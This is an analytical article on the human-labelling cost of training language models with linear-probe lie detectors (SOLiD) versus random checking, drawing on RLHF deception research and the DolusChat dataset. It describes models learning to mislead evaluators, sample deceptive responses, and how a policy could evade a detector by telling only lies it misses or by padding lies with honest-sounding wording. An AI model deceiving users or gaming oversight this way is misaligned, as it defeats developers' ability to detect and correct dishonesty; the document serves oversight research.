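# Counting the human labels a lie detector costs and the audits it saves

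## Costly labels, lie detectors and two ways to check a model's answers

A lie detector for a language model is a classifier, a program that scores how likely each of the model's responses is to be deceptive. Developers might use one to save human effort. A careful reviewer can tell whether a response is a lie, but careful review is slow and expensive, so developers may be able to check only some responses. Checking the ones the detector marks as suspicious should turn up more lies than checking the same number at random. But the detector has to learn from responses that careful reviewers have already labelled, which takes some of the effort it should save. If the detector is inaccurate, or lies are very rare, the labelling can take more effort than the detector saves.

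### Why training on human preferences can reward lies

Models' answers need checking because of the way developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly put it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for producing responses. This process measures which responses looked good to the people choosing, not which were true, so when a false answer looks better than a true one, training rewards the false answer.

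In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on 45 paid evaluators. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, yet the evaluators accepted wrong outputs far more often afterwards. In one question-answering experiment, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs of the trained models, so carelessness does not explain the change. The small models in this experiment may have been mistaken rather than lying, but training that rewards convincing errors also rewards convincing lies.

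It is less clear how strongly ordinary reviewers favour pleasing falsehoods. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a related bias towards responses that agree with the user in three large datasets of human choices. The two responses in a pair were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one more often, but the margins across all pairs were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of pairs in two datasets and about 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, since it was often strongest where the user was right. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, however, the margin reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, but was slightly negative in Community Alignment, which has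 annotators from five countries.

Even a slight bias in the data can matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn the rule of thumb that agreement is good, and how training a policy against that reward model can then strengthen the policy's tendency to agree.

Research on lie detectors simplifies all this into two kinds of reviewer. The first, a cheap labeller, is fooled by lies and therefore tends to prefer them to the truth. The second is a reviewer whom the developer trusts to recognise lies, and a costly label is this reviewer's judgement of whether one response is truthful or deceptive. Costly labels for every response would solve the problem, but Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, consider that far too expensive at the scale of modern training.

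### What a lie detector measures

Most of these detectors are linear probes. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one such list by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the logistic function. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, read the activations at the network's middle layer, at the end of the response. They choose the weights by logistic regression, so that known lies score near 1 and known truths near 0.

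A probe of this kind responds to more than style. Cundy and Gleave's probe scored a false claim that independent auditors had verified a company's achievements above 0.999, and scored it almost zero once a few small edits had made it true. But the probe missed a lie that they wrote by hand and padded with words typical of honest answers, such as "unfortunately", scoring it only 0.07. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own RLHF-trained models, it did little better than guessing, although the same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Perhaps a model that merely gets an answer wrong carries no internal sign of the right one.

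The detector can flag responses only after the developer sets a threshold. It then flags every response that scores above the threshold and passes the rest. Three rates describe the results, and the invented example below shows how to calculate them for 1,000 responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truthful responses | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

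The lie rate, written f, is the share of all responses that are lies, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful responses that it flags, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. The share of flags that are wrong is easy to confuse with the FPR, but it is 9 out of 89, or about 10%, and it changes with the lie rate even when the detector stays the same.

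Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so the detector catches more lies but also flags more truthful responses. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies. At an FPR of 1% it caught about 91%, and to catch more than 99% it had to flag more than 10% of the truthful responses.

### SOLiD and random checking

Cundy and Gleave named their procedure SOLiD, for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It has four steps.

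1. The developer draws responses at random and obtains a costly label for each one, until the sample contains enough lies to learn from.
2. The developer fits the probe to most of these labelled responses and uses the remainder to choose a threshold.
3. The probe scores every response in a much larger set. Flagged responses go to the costly labeller and the others go to the cheap labeller.
4. The developer converts the labellers' verdicts into pairs of preferred and rejected responses and trains the policy on them.

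The method therefore uses costly labels twice, first to build the detector and then to review whatever it flags. A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips the review and penalises every flagged response, so truthful responses flagged by mistake receive the same penalty as lies.

The detector has no role in step 4. In the version with reinforcement learning, the developer fine-tunes the model on the preferred responses, trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the policy against that reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The detector influences the policy only through the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain that this makes the policy less likely to learn to disguise its activations, though that remains possible. A lie that the detector misses still earns the highest reward, and in experiments some policies became honest while others became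 evasive.

Developers could end up running SOLiD without meaning to. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labellers a probe-based alarm amounts to the same procedure, because the same people are easily fooled when the alarm is silent and careful when it sounds.

Random checking uses no detector. The developer draws responses at random, spends costly labels on those and leaves the rest to the cheap labeller. Cundy and Gleave use it as the baseline for SOLiD, giving both methods the same number of costly labels and asking which one makes lying less rewarding. Under random checking, a lie's chance of being caught equals the share of all responses that the developer checks, while under SOLiD it equals the TPR. In the table above, reviewing the 89 responses the detector flags finds 80 lies, whereas reviewing 89 at random would find about nine. This comparison favours SOLiD because it leaves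 out the labels spent in step 1, and the result depends heavily on how many those are.

Random checking selects responses regardless of their content, so the policy cannot learn a style of lying that avoids it. Label counts don't measure this advantage.

### The payoffs

To work out whether a model gains by lying, both teams give an uncaught lie a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a caught lie −1. In standard SOLiD, a truthful response still earns 1 if the detector flags it, because the costly labeller recognises it as true. SOLiD-Defer gives a flagged truthful response −1.

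These payoffs also fix how often the labellers prefer a lie. The researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance of choosing the lie over the truth is

P(lie chosen) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)),

where R stands for the payoff. For an uncaught lie this is e² / (e² + e), or about 73%. For a caught lie it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e), or about 12%. Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, which is a slip. Hollinsworth and colleagues give 12%, and *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the 2025 experiments from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the matching 88% for choosing the truth.

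The 73% is a rather pessimistic assumption. It is well above the 52% to 59% that follows from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures, though the comparison is loose because they measured agreeableness rather than falsehood. A developer whose cheap labellers were harder to fool would need fewer costly labels under either method.

Cundy and Gleave argue that the cheap labellers would still be useful in real training, even if they prefer lies, because they can tell a good honest answer from a poor one. The experiments cannot show this benefit, since the data contain no measure of quality apart from truth.

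### DolusChat and its simulated labels

Those data are DolusChat, a set of 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. Cundy and Gleave produced it with three commercial language models. Each prompt gives an AI assistant a role and several pieces of background, at least one of which the assistant has some reason to hide, followed by a question from a user. In one example, the background includes a log entry showing that new irrigation units have raised efficiency by 10%, far below the manufacturer's claim of 40%. When the user asks how the units are doing, the truthful response gives the 10% figure and the deceptive one claims almost 50%. Other deceptive responses leave out the awkward fact or play it down.

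Cundy and Gleave split the prompts into three separate sets. They used 58,500 to train the policy, 3,250 for the detector (2,925 to fit it and 325 to set its threshold) and 3,250 for the final evaluation of the trained policies. Each prompt comes with two responses, so the policy training set has 117,000 responses, which they round to 120,000 when counting labels. Exactly half of these responses are lies, though Cundy and Gleave consider a lower rate more realistic. After filtering, Hollinsworth and colleagues had slightly smaller sets, with 3,244 examples for the detector and 55,065 for training.

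Both studies took their costly labels from the dataset rather than from human reviewers, since the dataset already identifies the lie in each pair. The cheap labeller is also simulated, and chooses at random with a 73% chance of picking the uncaught lie. So neither study measured how long a trustworthy judgement takes or how often a trusted reviewer gets one wrong.

People did label a few responses, but only to check GPT-4o, the language model that judged the trained policies' answers. Cundy and Gleave labelled 100 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 91. On review, they found that three of the nine disagreements were their own mistakes. The sample is small, but if the people who built the dataset made mistakes, hired reviewers probably would too. For the later study, one annotator labelled 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%.

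Lies are also easier for reviewers to catch in DolusChat than they would be in most real work, because the evidence against each lie is in the prompt. For this reason, Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting somewhat contrived and expect that a monitor that simply reads the text would outperform a probe. They also list simplifications in the procedure. Every comparison pairs a truth with a lie, whereas real preference data pair responses more or less at random. A separate labeller also judges each response in a pair, although in practice one person would compare the two.

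### Why count labels and not money

The studies include no measured review times or wages, so we cannot put a price on either method. We can still count costly labels, a measure that does not depend on the task, whereas prices vary enormously. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the SOLiD experiments, estimated that a detailed search for deception in a coding agent's transcript could cost thousands of dollars. If the average label costs the same under both methods, needing half as many labels halves the review bill in either case.

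Computing time matters less than labeling time. Collecting the activations for Cundy and Gleave's detector took about an hour on two H100 graphics processors, out of roughly 16 hours for a full run with reinforcement learning. Most of the other 15 hours would be necessary under random checking too. At three minutes each, 1,000 labels take 50 hours of a person's time.

The condition about average cost may fail, however, because flagged responses are not a random sample. If they tend to be longer or more ambiguous than the rest, labelling one costs more than labelling a randomly chosen response, and the count would make SOLiD look cheaper than it is. The count also treats every costly label as correct and as the work of one person. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, the accepted answers came from three to five people working without a time limit, so a single trustworthy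 label may combine several people's judgements.

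## The total number of labels and the break-even point

In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave use a formula for the number of costly labels to compare SOLiD with random checking. They want to know why a developer might be tempted to use SOLiD, and do not claim that it is the best way to oversee a model. They conclude that it has no clear advantage when half of all responses are lies but can have a large one when lies are rarer. The formula also shows how many responses a developer must have before the detector saves as many labels as it took to build.

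### What the labels pay for

Suppose that nobody has labelled any responses yet. Let n_total be the number of responses in the policy's training set, n_train the number of lies that the detector needs as training examples, and f the lie rate. On average, SOLiD then uses

labels = n_train / f + n_total × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)).

The first term, n_train / f, is the average number of labels needed to find enough lies to train on by labelling random responses. If one response in ten is a lie, each lie takes ten labels on average, and 3,000 lies take 30,000. The search also yields 27,000 truthful responses, far more than the detector needs as examples of honesty.

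The second term is the cost of reviewing what the detector flags. The training set contains n_total × f lies, and the detector flags a share of them equal to the TPR. It also contains n_total × (1 − f) truthful responses, and the detector flags a share of those equal to the FPR. Together these make up the flag rate, the share of all responses that the detector flags, written g:

g = TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f).

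In the earlier example, the detector flagged 89 of 1,000 responses, so g was 8.9%.

Finding lies for training takes the same number of labels however many responses the developer later screens, while the number of labels needed to review flags grows in proportion to n_total. When lies are rarer, finding them takes more labels, but there are fewer flags to review.

### How many lies a reviewer must catch

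The payoffs (2 for an uncaught lie, 1 for the truth, −1 for a caught lie) determine how much checking is enough. If reviewers catch a share q of the lies, the average reward for lying is

(1 − q) × 2 + q × (−1) = 2 − 3q.

This falls below 1, the reward for telling the truth, once q is greater than one third. The threshold is the required catch rate, q*. For any set of payoffs,

q* = (uncaught lie − truth) / (uncaught lie − caught lie) = (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3.

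The numerator is what the policy gains from an undetected lie, and the denominator is what it loses from a detected one. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the same payoffs, so their threshold is also one third.

Under random checking, the developer therefore has to label a third of the responses, or 40,000 out of 120,000. (At exactly 40,000, lying and telling the truth are equally rewarding, so the developer needs one more label.) This number doesn't depend on the lie rate. If half the responses are lies, 40,000 random checks catch 20,000 of the 60,000 lies. If a tenth are lies, the checks catch 4,000 of the 12,000, and the other 36,000 labels go to truthful responses. The checks catch a third of the lies in both cases, so they discourage lying equally well.

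Under SOLiD, the catch rate is the TPR, so with a TPR below one third, lying would still have a higher average reward than telling the truth, even if reviewers checked every flag. With a TPR of 80%, the average reward for lying is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, far below the reward for the truth. The lie rate and the FPR affect the number of labels needed but not the average reward for lying.

### Three cases with 120,000 responses

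Cundy and Gleave work through three cases, all with 120,000 responses and a TPR of 80%. Case A is a rounded version of their main experiment, case B lowers the lie rate, and case C also replaces the detector with one trained on a tenth as many lies.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie rate | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Lies used to train the detector | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| FPR | 1% | 1% | 5% |
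| Labels spent finding those lies | 6,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged lies to review | 48,000 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| False alarms to review | 600 | 1,080 | 5,400 |
| Total labels | 54,600 | 40,680 | 18,000 |

In case A, 88% of the labels go to lies that the detector has correctly flagged. In case B, the detector flags far fewer lies because there are far fewer, but finding the training examples takes five times as many labels as in case A and accounts for 74% of the total. Case C cuts that search from 30,000 labels to 3,000. Its less accurate detector raises 4,320 more false alarms, which is small compared with the 27,000 labels saved. Cundy and Gleave take the error rates for case C from a detector they trained on 300 examples, so the result depends on whether 300 examples are enough.

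### Equal budgets and smallest budgets

Cundy and Gleave compare random checking with SOLiD at equal budgets. In case A, 54,600 labels cover 45.5% of the responses, well above a third, so random checking also makes honesty the better choice. In case B, 40,680 labels cover 33.9%, which is barely enough. In case C, 18,000 labels cover 15%, so lying would earn more than telling the truth under random checking, but would still earn −0.4 under SOLiD.

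A developer who wants to save labels would instead ask how few each method needs. Cundy and Gleave do not make this comparison, but the results below follow from their formula. Random checking needs 40,000 labels in every case.

| | SOLiD | Random checking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 54,600 | 40,000 | SOLiD costs 14,600 more |
| Case B | 40,680 | 40,000 | SOLiD costs 680 more |
| Case C | 18,000 | 40,000 | SOLiD saves 22,000 |

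At three minutes a label, the saving in case C comes to 1,100 hours of work.

The same method is always better in both comparisons. Random checking makes lying unprofitable only with more than 40,000 labels. When SOLiD's budget is above that number, random checking with the same budget would make lying unprofitable, and SOLiD uses more labels than random checking needs.

Case B shows most clearly that a detector has to save more labels than it takes to build. The detector works well, letting the developer review 10,680 flags instead of making 40,000 random checks, which saves 29,320 labels. But building it took 30,000 labels, so the developer uses 680 more in total than with random checks alone.

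In case A, SOLiD needs more labels than random checking for a different reason. The detector correctly flags 48,000 of the 60,000 lies, and reviewing those flags alone takes more than the 40,000 labels that random checking needs. SOLiD would need more labels even if training the detector took none and it never raised a false alarm. It does catch 80% of the lies, while 40,000 random checks catch a third. Catching 80% by random checking would take 96,000 labels. But if the only aim is to make lying unprofitable, SOLiD as Cundy and Gleave define it reviews more lies than it has to, and a developer could save labels by reviewing only some of the flags.

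These results qualify the claim that SOLiD has a clear advantage when lies are rarer. Going from case A to case B cuts the lie rate from 50% to 10% but brings SOLiD only to a near tie. The large saving appears in case C, which has the same lie rate as case B but a detector that needs fewer labels to train. Cundy and Gleave's own closing remarks are more accurate, because they attribute the advantage to the combination of low lie rates and detectors that need few training labels.

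### How close case B is

A difference of 680 labels is less than 2% of the total, and several details the formula omits are large enough to reverse it.

The total number of labels depends partly on chance. Finding 3,000 lies takes 30,000 random draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 520. If the number of flags also varies somewhat, SOLiD would use fewer than 40,000 labels about one time in ten.

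The total also depends on what happens to the responses used to train the detector. Cundy and Gleave assume that these stay out of the policy's training set. Suppose instead that the developer draws the 30,000 responses from the 120,000 and keeps them, with their labels, for training the policy. The detector then screens only the remaining 90,000 responses and flags 8,010 of them. The total drops to 38,010 labels, so SOLiD needs 1,990 fewer than the alternative.

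The developer may also want a margin of safety, because a catch rate of exactly one third makes lying and honesty equally rewarding and so gives little incentive to be honest. If the target were 34%, random checking would need 40,800 labels, slightly more than SOLiD. SOLiD already catches 80%, so it would need no extra labels to meet the higher target.

The test of average reward is a simplification, because the reward model is trained only on the labellers' choices, not on the payoffs. Labellers favour an uncaught lie 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time, so if reviewers catch a share q of the lies, labellers prefer the lie in roughly 0.73 − 0.61q of the pairs. A reward model that could not tell caught lies from uncaught ones would favour lies until that fraction fell below one half, which happens when q reaches about 38%. This is somewhat above the one third that the test of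 average reward requires. By this stricter test, random checking needs about 45,300 labels, and SOLiD wins case B by about 4,600 labels. Cases A and C come out as before.

All four details favour SOLiD, but the formula also leaves out some labels that SOLiD would need, so Case B is best read as a tie.

### If the cheap labellers are harder to fool

The assumption that cheap labellers prefer an uncaught lie 73% of the time matters more than any of these details. The 59% and 52% preferences for agreeable responses in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data are only a loose guide to preferences for lies, but they illustrate how the result would change if the rate were lower.

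Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% preference corresponds to a payoff of about 1.36 for an uncaught lie. If the other payoffs stay the same, the required catch rate is 0.36 / 2.36, or about 15%. Random checking of 120,000 responses then needs about 18,500 labels, and SOLiD's saving in case C falls from 22,000 labels to about 500. With a 52% preference, the required catch rate is below 4% and random checking needs only about 4,600 labels, fewer than SOLiD uses in any of the three cases.

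In these examples, SOLiD would catch far more lies than necessary, so the developer could again save labels by reviewing only some of the flags. But the large saving in case C depends on cheap labellers who are fooled by most lies. The less often they are fooled, the harder it is for a detector to save as many labels as its training uses.

### The published rewards

The label counts in Cundy and Gleave's appendix are correct, but the rewards they calculate from them are not. They use the equation given above for the average reward for lying under random checking, with q equal to the number of labels divided by 120,000. In case A, this equation gives 2 − 3 × 0.455 = 0.635. The preprint gives different values in all three cases.

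| | Share of responses checked | Reward for lying, as published | Reward for lying, from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 45.5% | −0.29 | 0.635 |
| Case B | 33.9% | 0.24 | 0.983 |
| Case C | 15.0% | 1.475 | 1.55 |

Double-counting the detector's training labels would produce the published figure for case C exactly and come close for case B, at 0.233. But it would give 0.485 for case A, so this error alone cannot explain all three figures.

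Each corrected figure is on the same side of 1 as the published one, so Cundy and Gleave's conclusions about which method would encourage honesty stand, but the margins change a good deal. With the published reward of 0.24 for lying in case B, random checking would seem to discourage lies easily. The correct reward is 0.983, barely below the reward of 1 for the truth. This is the same near tie as before, since the gap of 0.017 comes from the 680 labels beyond 40,000.

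All three errors also make random checking look more effective than it is. In case A, the published figures for the two methods are almost equal, at −0.29 for random checking and −0.4 for SOLiD. The correct figure for random checking is 0.635, so SOLiD discourages lying much more strongly for the same number of labels.

### The number of responses at which SOLiD breaks even

SOLiD needs fewer labels than random checking when

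n_train / f + n_total × g < q* × n_total.

Solving this for the number of responses gives

n_total > n_train / (f × (q* − g)).

The solution holds only if the flag rate g is below q*. The TPR must also be above q*, or SOLiD will not make lying unprofitable at any price.

The difference q* − g is the number of labels the detector saves per response once it is running. In case B it is 0.333 − 0.089 = 0.244, or roughly one label for every four responses. At that rate the developer recovers the 30,000 training labels after about 122,800 responses, slightly more than the 120,000 in the example. In case C the detector saves less per response, 0.208 of a label, but it has only 3,000 training labels to recover and breaks even at 14,400 responses. In case A the flag rate of 40.5% is above the required catch rate, so every additional response adds to the loss and SOLiD never breaks even.

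Beyond the break-even point, the number of labels saved grows quickly. With twice as many responses (240,000), SOLiD would need 51,360 labels in case B, while random checking would need 80,000. As the number of responses grows, the training labels become a negligible part of the total, and the ratio of SOLiD's labels to random checking's approaches g / q*, which is 27% in case B and 37.5% in case C.

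The less accurate detector breaks even much sooner, but the more accurate one saves more in the long run. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a developer might deliberately choose a less accurate detector because it needs fewer labels. At a lie rate of 10%, finding the 2,700 extra lies in case B takes 27,000 labels. The extra lies lower the FPR from 5% to 1%, which avoids 36 false alarms per 1,000 responses. The developer makes up for these extra labels after 750,000 responses, when both detectors need 96,750 labels in total. For any smaller set, the less accurate detector is the better choice, provided that it really does catch 80% of lies.

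### Using an early detector to find more lies

A developer may be able to do both. Cundy and Gleave mention a strategy, which they do not test, of training the detector during labelling and using it to decide which responses to label next.

Of the 15,000 responses that the detector in case C flags, 9,600 (64%) are lies. A developer who had trained this detector on 300 lies could look for the next 2,700 among its flags, where finding each lie would take about 1.6 labels instead of ten. The search would take roughly 4,200 labels instead of 27,000. Adding the 3,000 labels used to find the first 300 lies and the 10,680 for the flags in case B gives a total of about 17,900. This is slightly less than the total in case C, and the developer ends up with the more accurate detector.

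This estimate is probably optimistic. The early detector would supply only the kinds of lies it already recognises, so the improved detector might learn little about the kinds the early one misses. The developer would have to keep labelling some randomly chosen responses to find those.

### Skipping the review of flags

SOLiD-Defer penalises flagged responses without review, which removes the second term of the formula. Cundy and Gleave calculate that this saves 48,600 labels in case A. Only the training labels remain, which number 6,000 in case A, 30,000 in case B and 3,000 in case C. All three totals are below the 40,000 that random checking needs, and the break-even points fall to 18,000 responses in case A, 90,000 in case B and 9,000 in case C.

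Because flagged truths now earn −1, the average reward for honesty drops from 1 to 1 − 2 × FPR. To compensate, the detector must catch a larger share of lies, (1 + 2 × FPR) / 3. That share is 34% at an FPR of 1% and about 37% at 5%, both far below the assumed TPR of 80%, so SOLiD-Defer looks favorable on average rewards alone. But false alarms also make some truthful answers earn less than others, which could teach the policy to avoid the detector as well as to avoid lying.

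### The assumption that the policy does not adapt

All of these results assume that the policy cannot learn which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave say so when they introduce the average reward, which they describe as a guide to a policy that maximises reward but cannot fool the detector.

The assumption matters because an average can hide large differences between lies. Random checking gives every lie the same risk of being caught, but a detector with a fixed threshold gives the same response the same score every time. With a TPR of 80%, the detector catches four lies in five, which earn −1, and misses the fifth, which earns 2, more than an honest response would. A policy that lies without regard to the detector averages −0.4 and would do better to be honest, but a policy that learned to tell only the lies the detector misses would earn 2 every time.

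The TPR would then no longer describe the lies that the policy tells. Reviewers would have no flags to check, and the label count would fall while lying increased, so a low label count doesn't prove that the method is working. A TPR above one third is therefore a minimum requirement, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. In Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement learning experiments, detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies in the training data generally produced policies that lied most of the time.

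## How detector errors, rare lies and uncounted labels change the result

Cundy and Gleave changed the lie rate once and the detector once. Their formula also gives results for other values, which most developers will have. The calculations below start from cases B and C and change one assumption at a time. The training set always has 120,000 responses, and random checking needs 40,000 labels unless the required catch rate changes. None of these results appears in the published papers.

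### Lie rates that are too low or too high

Both detectors in this table catch 80% of lies. One was trained on 300 lies and has an FPR of 5%, as in case C. The other was trained on 3,000 lies and has an FPR of 1%, as in case B.

| Lie rate | Labels with the 300-lie detector | Labels with the 3,000-lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,900 | 302,148 |
| 5% | 16,500 | 65,940 |
| 10% | 18,000 | 40,680 |
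| 20% | 25,500 | 35,160 |
| 30% | 34,000 | 39,640 |
| 40% | 42,750 | 46,620 |
| 50% | 51,600 | 54,600 |

The 300-lie detector beats random checking at lie rates between about 0.9% and 37%. The 3,000-lie detector beats it only between about 10.3% and 30.6%, and saves at most about 5,100 labels, at a lie rate near 18%.

At low lie rates, the search for training examples uses up the labels the detector would otherwise save. With a lie rate of 0.9%, finding 300 lies takes about 33,200 labels, and reviewing flags takes the other 6,800. At 1%, a developer looking for 3,000 lies would have to label 300,000 responses, more than the whole training set. At high lie rates, the search takes few labels, but there are too many flags to review. With a lie rate of 37%, finding 300 lies takes about 800 labels and reviewing flags takes 39,200, although nine in ten of those flags are correct.

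More data mainly lowers the minimum lie rate at which the detector reduces total human labelling. With 1.2 million responses, the 3,000-lie detector would do so at lie rates between about 0.8% and 40%. The upper limit cannot exceed (q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), about 41% for this detector, because at that lie rate the detector flags a third of all responses.

For comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that before any SOLiD training, the smallest models lied on around 80% of DolusChat prompts and the largest on fewer than 20%. These prompts all give the model something to hide, so models presumably lie less often in ordinary use.

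The measured rate also depends on what counts as a lie. For one 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o classified 23.5% of responses as deceptive under one set of instructions and 30.0% under a stricter set that also counted important omissions. The 3,000-lie detector would save about 3,800 labels at the lower rate but only 360 at the higher one. A human annotator reviewed the 27 responses that GPT-4o classified differently under the two sets, and agreed with the stricter classification on 15 and the looser one on 10.

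### False alarms and missed lies

One extra percentage point of FPR adds 0.01 × (1 − f) × n_total labels, because false alarms come from the truthful responses. One extra point of TPR adds 0.01 × f × n_total labels, because correct flags come from the lies. At a lie rate f of 10%, the increases are 1,080 and 120 labels. At 1%, they are 1,188 and 12, so a point of FPR adds 99 times as many labels as a point of TPR.

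Each extra label from a higher TPR catches a lie, while each one from a higher FPR goes to a truthful response and leaves its reward unchanged.

In case C, using the detector takes fewer human labels than random checking as long as its FPR is below about 25%. In case B, the FPR would have to be below 0.4%, because the search for training lies has already taken 30,000 labels. If the lie rate in case C fell to 1%, the FPR limit would drop to 7.6%, which some detectors far exceed on unfamiliar data.

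However, changing the threshold changes both error rates. The next table shows case B under three measured settings of Cundy and Gleave's detector.

| Threshold | Flags to review | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.1%, TPR 68% | 8,268 | 38,268 |
| FPR 1%, TPR 91% | 12,000 | 42,000 |
| FPR 10%, TPR 99% | 22,680 | 52,680 |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one requires about 1.4 more labels for each additional lie caught. Loosening the threshold one step further requires about 11 more labels per additional lie, slightly more than it takes to find one by labelling responses at random.

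The strictest of the three thresholds requires the fewest labels, and with it SOLiD wins even case B. But it catches only 68% of lies. In the reinforcement learning experiments, policies tended to become deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70%, so training with this threshold may produce a deceptive policy.

A strict threshold can push even a good detector below the required catch rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truth, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, less than the one third needed to make lying unprofitable.

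A second detector in the benchmark, which also covered concealment and equivocation, had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 35.9% at the looser setting. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a detector is usable at a low FPR. The false alarm rates here are per turn, and an agent's run can contain many turns, so the share of honest runs flagged could be higher.

### Reviewing only some of the flags

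A developer can avoid catching more lies than necessary by sending only a random share of the flags to the costly labeller. To catch a fraction q* of all lies, that share has to be q* / TPR, which is about 42% when q* is one third and the TPR is 80%.

| | Every flag reviewed | 42% of flags reviewed | Random checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 54,600 | 26,250 | 40,000 |
| Case B | 40,680 | 34,450 | 40,000 |
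| Case C | 18,000 | 9,250 | 40,000 |

SOLiD now does better than random checking in all three cases. Lies are more concentrated among the flags than in the training set as a whole, so labeling a flag catches more lies than labeling a random example. One flag review replaces TPR / g random checks, which is about two in case A, nine in case B and six in case C.

Partial review also greatly raises the highest lie rate at which a detector saves more human review than it requires. The range is now about 0.8% to 99% for the 300-lie detector and about 8.3% to 92% for the 3,000-lie detector. The lower limits barely change because reviewing fewer flags doesn't reduce the labeling needed to find lies for training.

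Reviewing fewer flags reduces the developer's margin of safety. Lying earns −0.4 on average when every flag is reviewed. When 42% are reviewed, it earns 1, the same as honesty, so in practice the developer should review somewhat more than 42%. A developer who wanted to catch half of all lies would need 60,000 random checks. SOLiD could catch the same share by reviewing 62.5% of its flags, for a total of 36,375 labels in case A, 36,675 in case B and 12,375 in case C. The more lies a developer wants to catch, up to the detector's TPR, the more labels the detector saves.

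Cundy and Gleave suggest using the score to choose which flags humans review, instead of choosing at random. The developer would accept the detector's verdict when the score is extremely high or low and pay for a label only when the verdict is uncertain. Lies with very high scores would receive the penalty without review, so the catch rate could stay near 80%. But it is hard to know how far to trust the extreme scores.

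Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, place two thresholds on a classifier's score and leave the cases between them undecided. They set the thresholds using a separate labelled sample, so that both error rates among the decided cases stay below chosen limits with high probability. This guarantee still holds if the lie rate changes, provided that the distribution of detector scores stays the same for lies and for truths. Rava and Gang tested the method on predictions of reoffending and credit default, not on lie detectors.

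### Keeping the labels from the search

Keeping the detector's training responses in the policy's training set makes SOLiD the winner in case B but does not change the winner in the other two cases. When every flag is reviewed, the total falls only to 52,170 labels in case A and 17,625 in case C.

The saving is larger when the developer also reviews only some of the flags. In case B, the search labels a quarter of all responses and catches 3,000 lies. Making lying unprofitable requires catching 4,000, so flag reviews need to catch only 1,000 more, which takes about 1,100 labels. The total is about 31,100 labels, compared with 23,200 in case A and 8,800 in case C.

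If the search covers a third of the training set, the developer has already done all the random checks needed for honesty, so using the detector can't save any labels. This happens at a lie rate of 7.5% for the 3,000-lie detector and 0.75% for the 300-lie detector. At any higher lie rate, checking flagged responses for the remainder takes fewer labels than continuing with random checks.

Keeping these labels also gives some protection against a policy that learns which lies the detector misses. Without the labels, those lies always earn a reward of 2. With them, a costly labeller would check a quarter of those lies in case B, lowering their average reward to 1.25. That is still more than the reward for honesty, but the incentive to lie is much smaller. In case C, where the search covers only 2.5% of responses, the average would be 1.93.

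### Counting preferences instead of average rewards

Judging by the labellers' choices instead of average rewards raises the required catch rate from one third to about 38%.

The results differ because the Bradley–Terry formula compresses large reward gaps. An uncaught lie earns 1 more than the truth and a caught lie earns 2 less, so in average reward one caught lie cancels two uncaught ones. Labellers prefer an uncaught lie to the truth 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split, and a caught lie 12% of the time, 38 points below it. In preferences, one caught lie therefore cancels only about 1.65 uncaught ones, so reviewers have to catch more lies.

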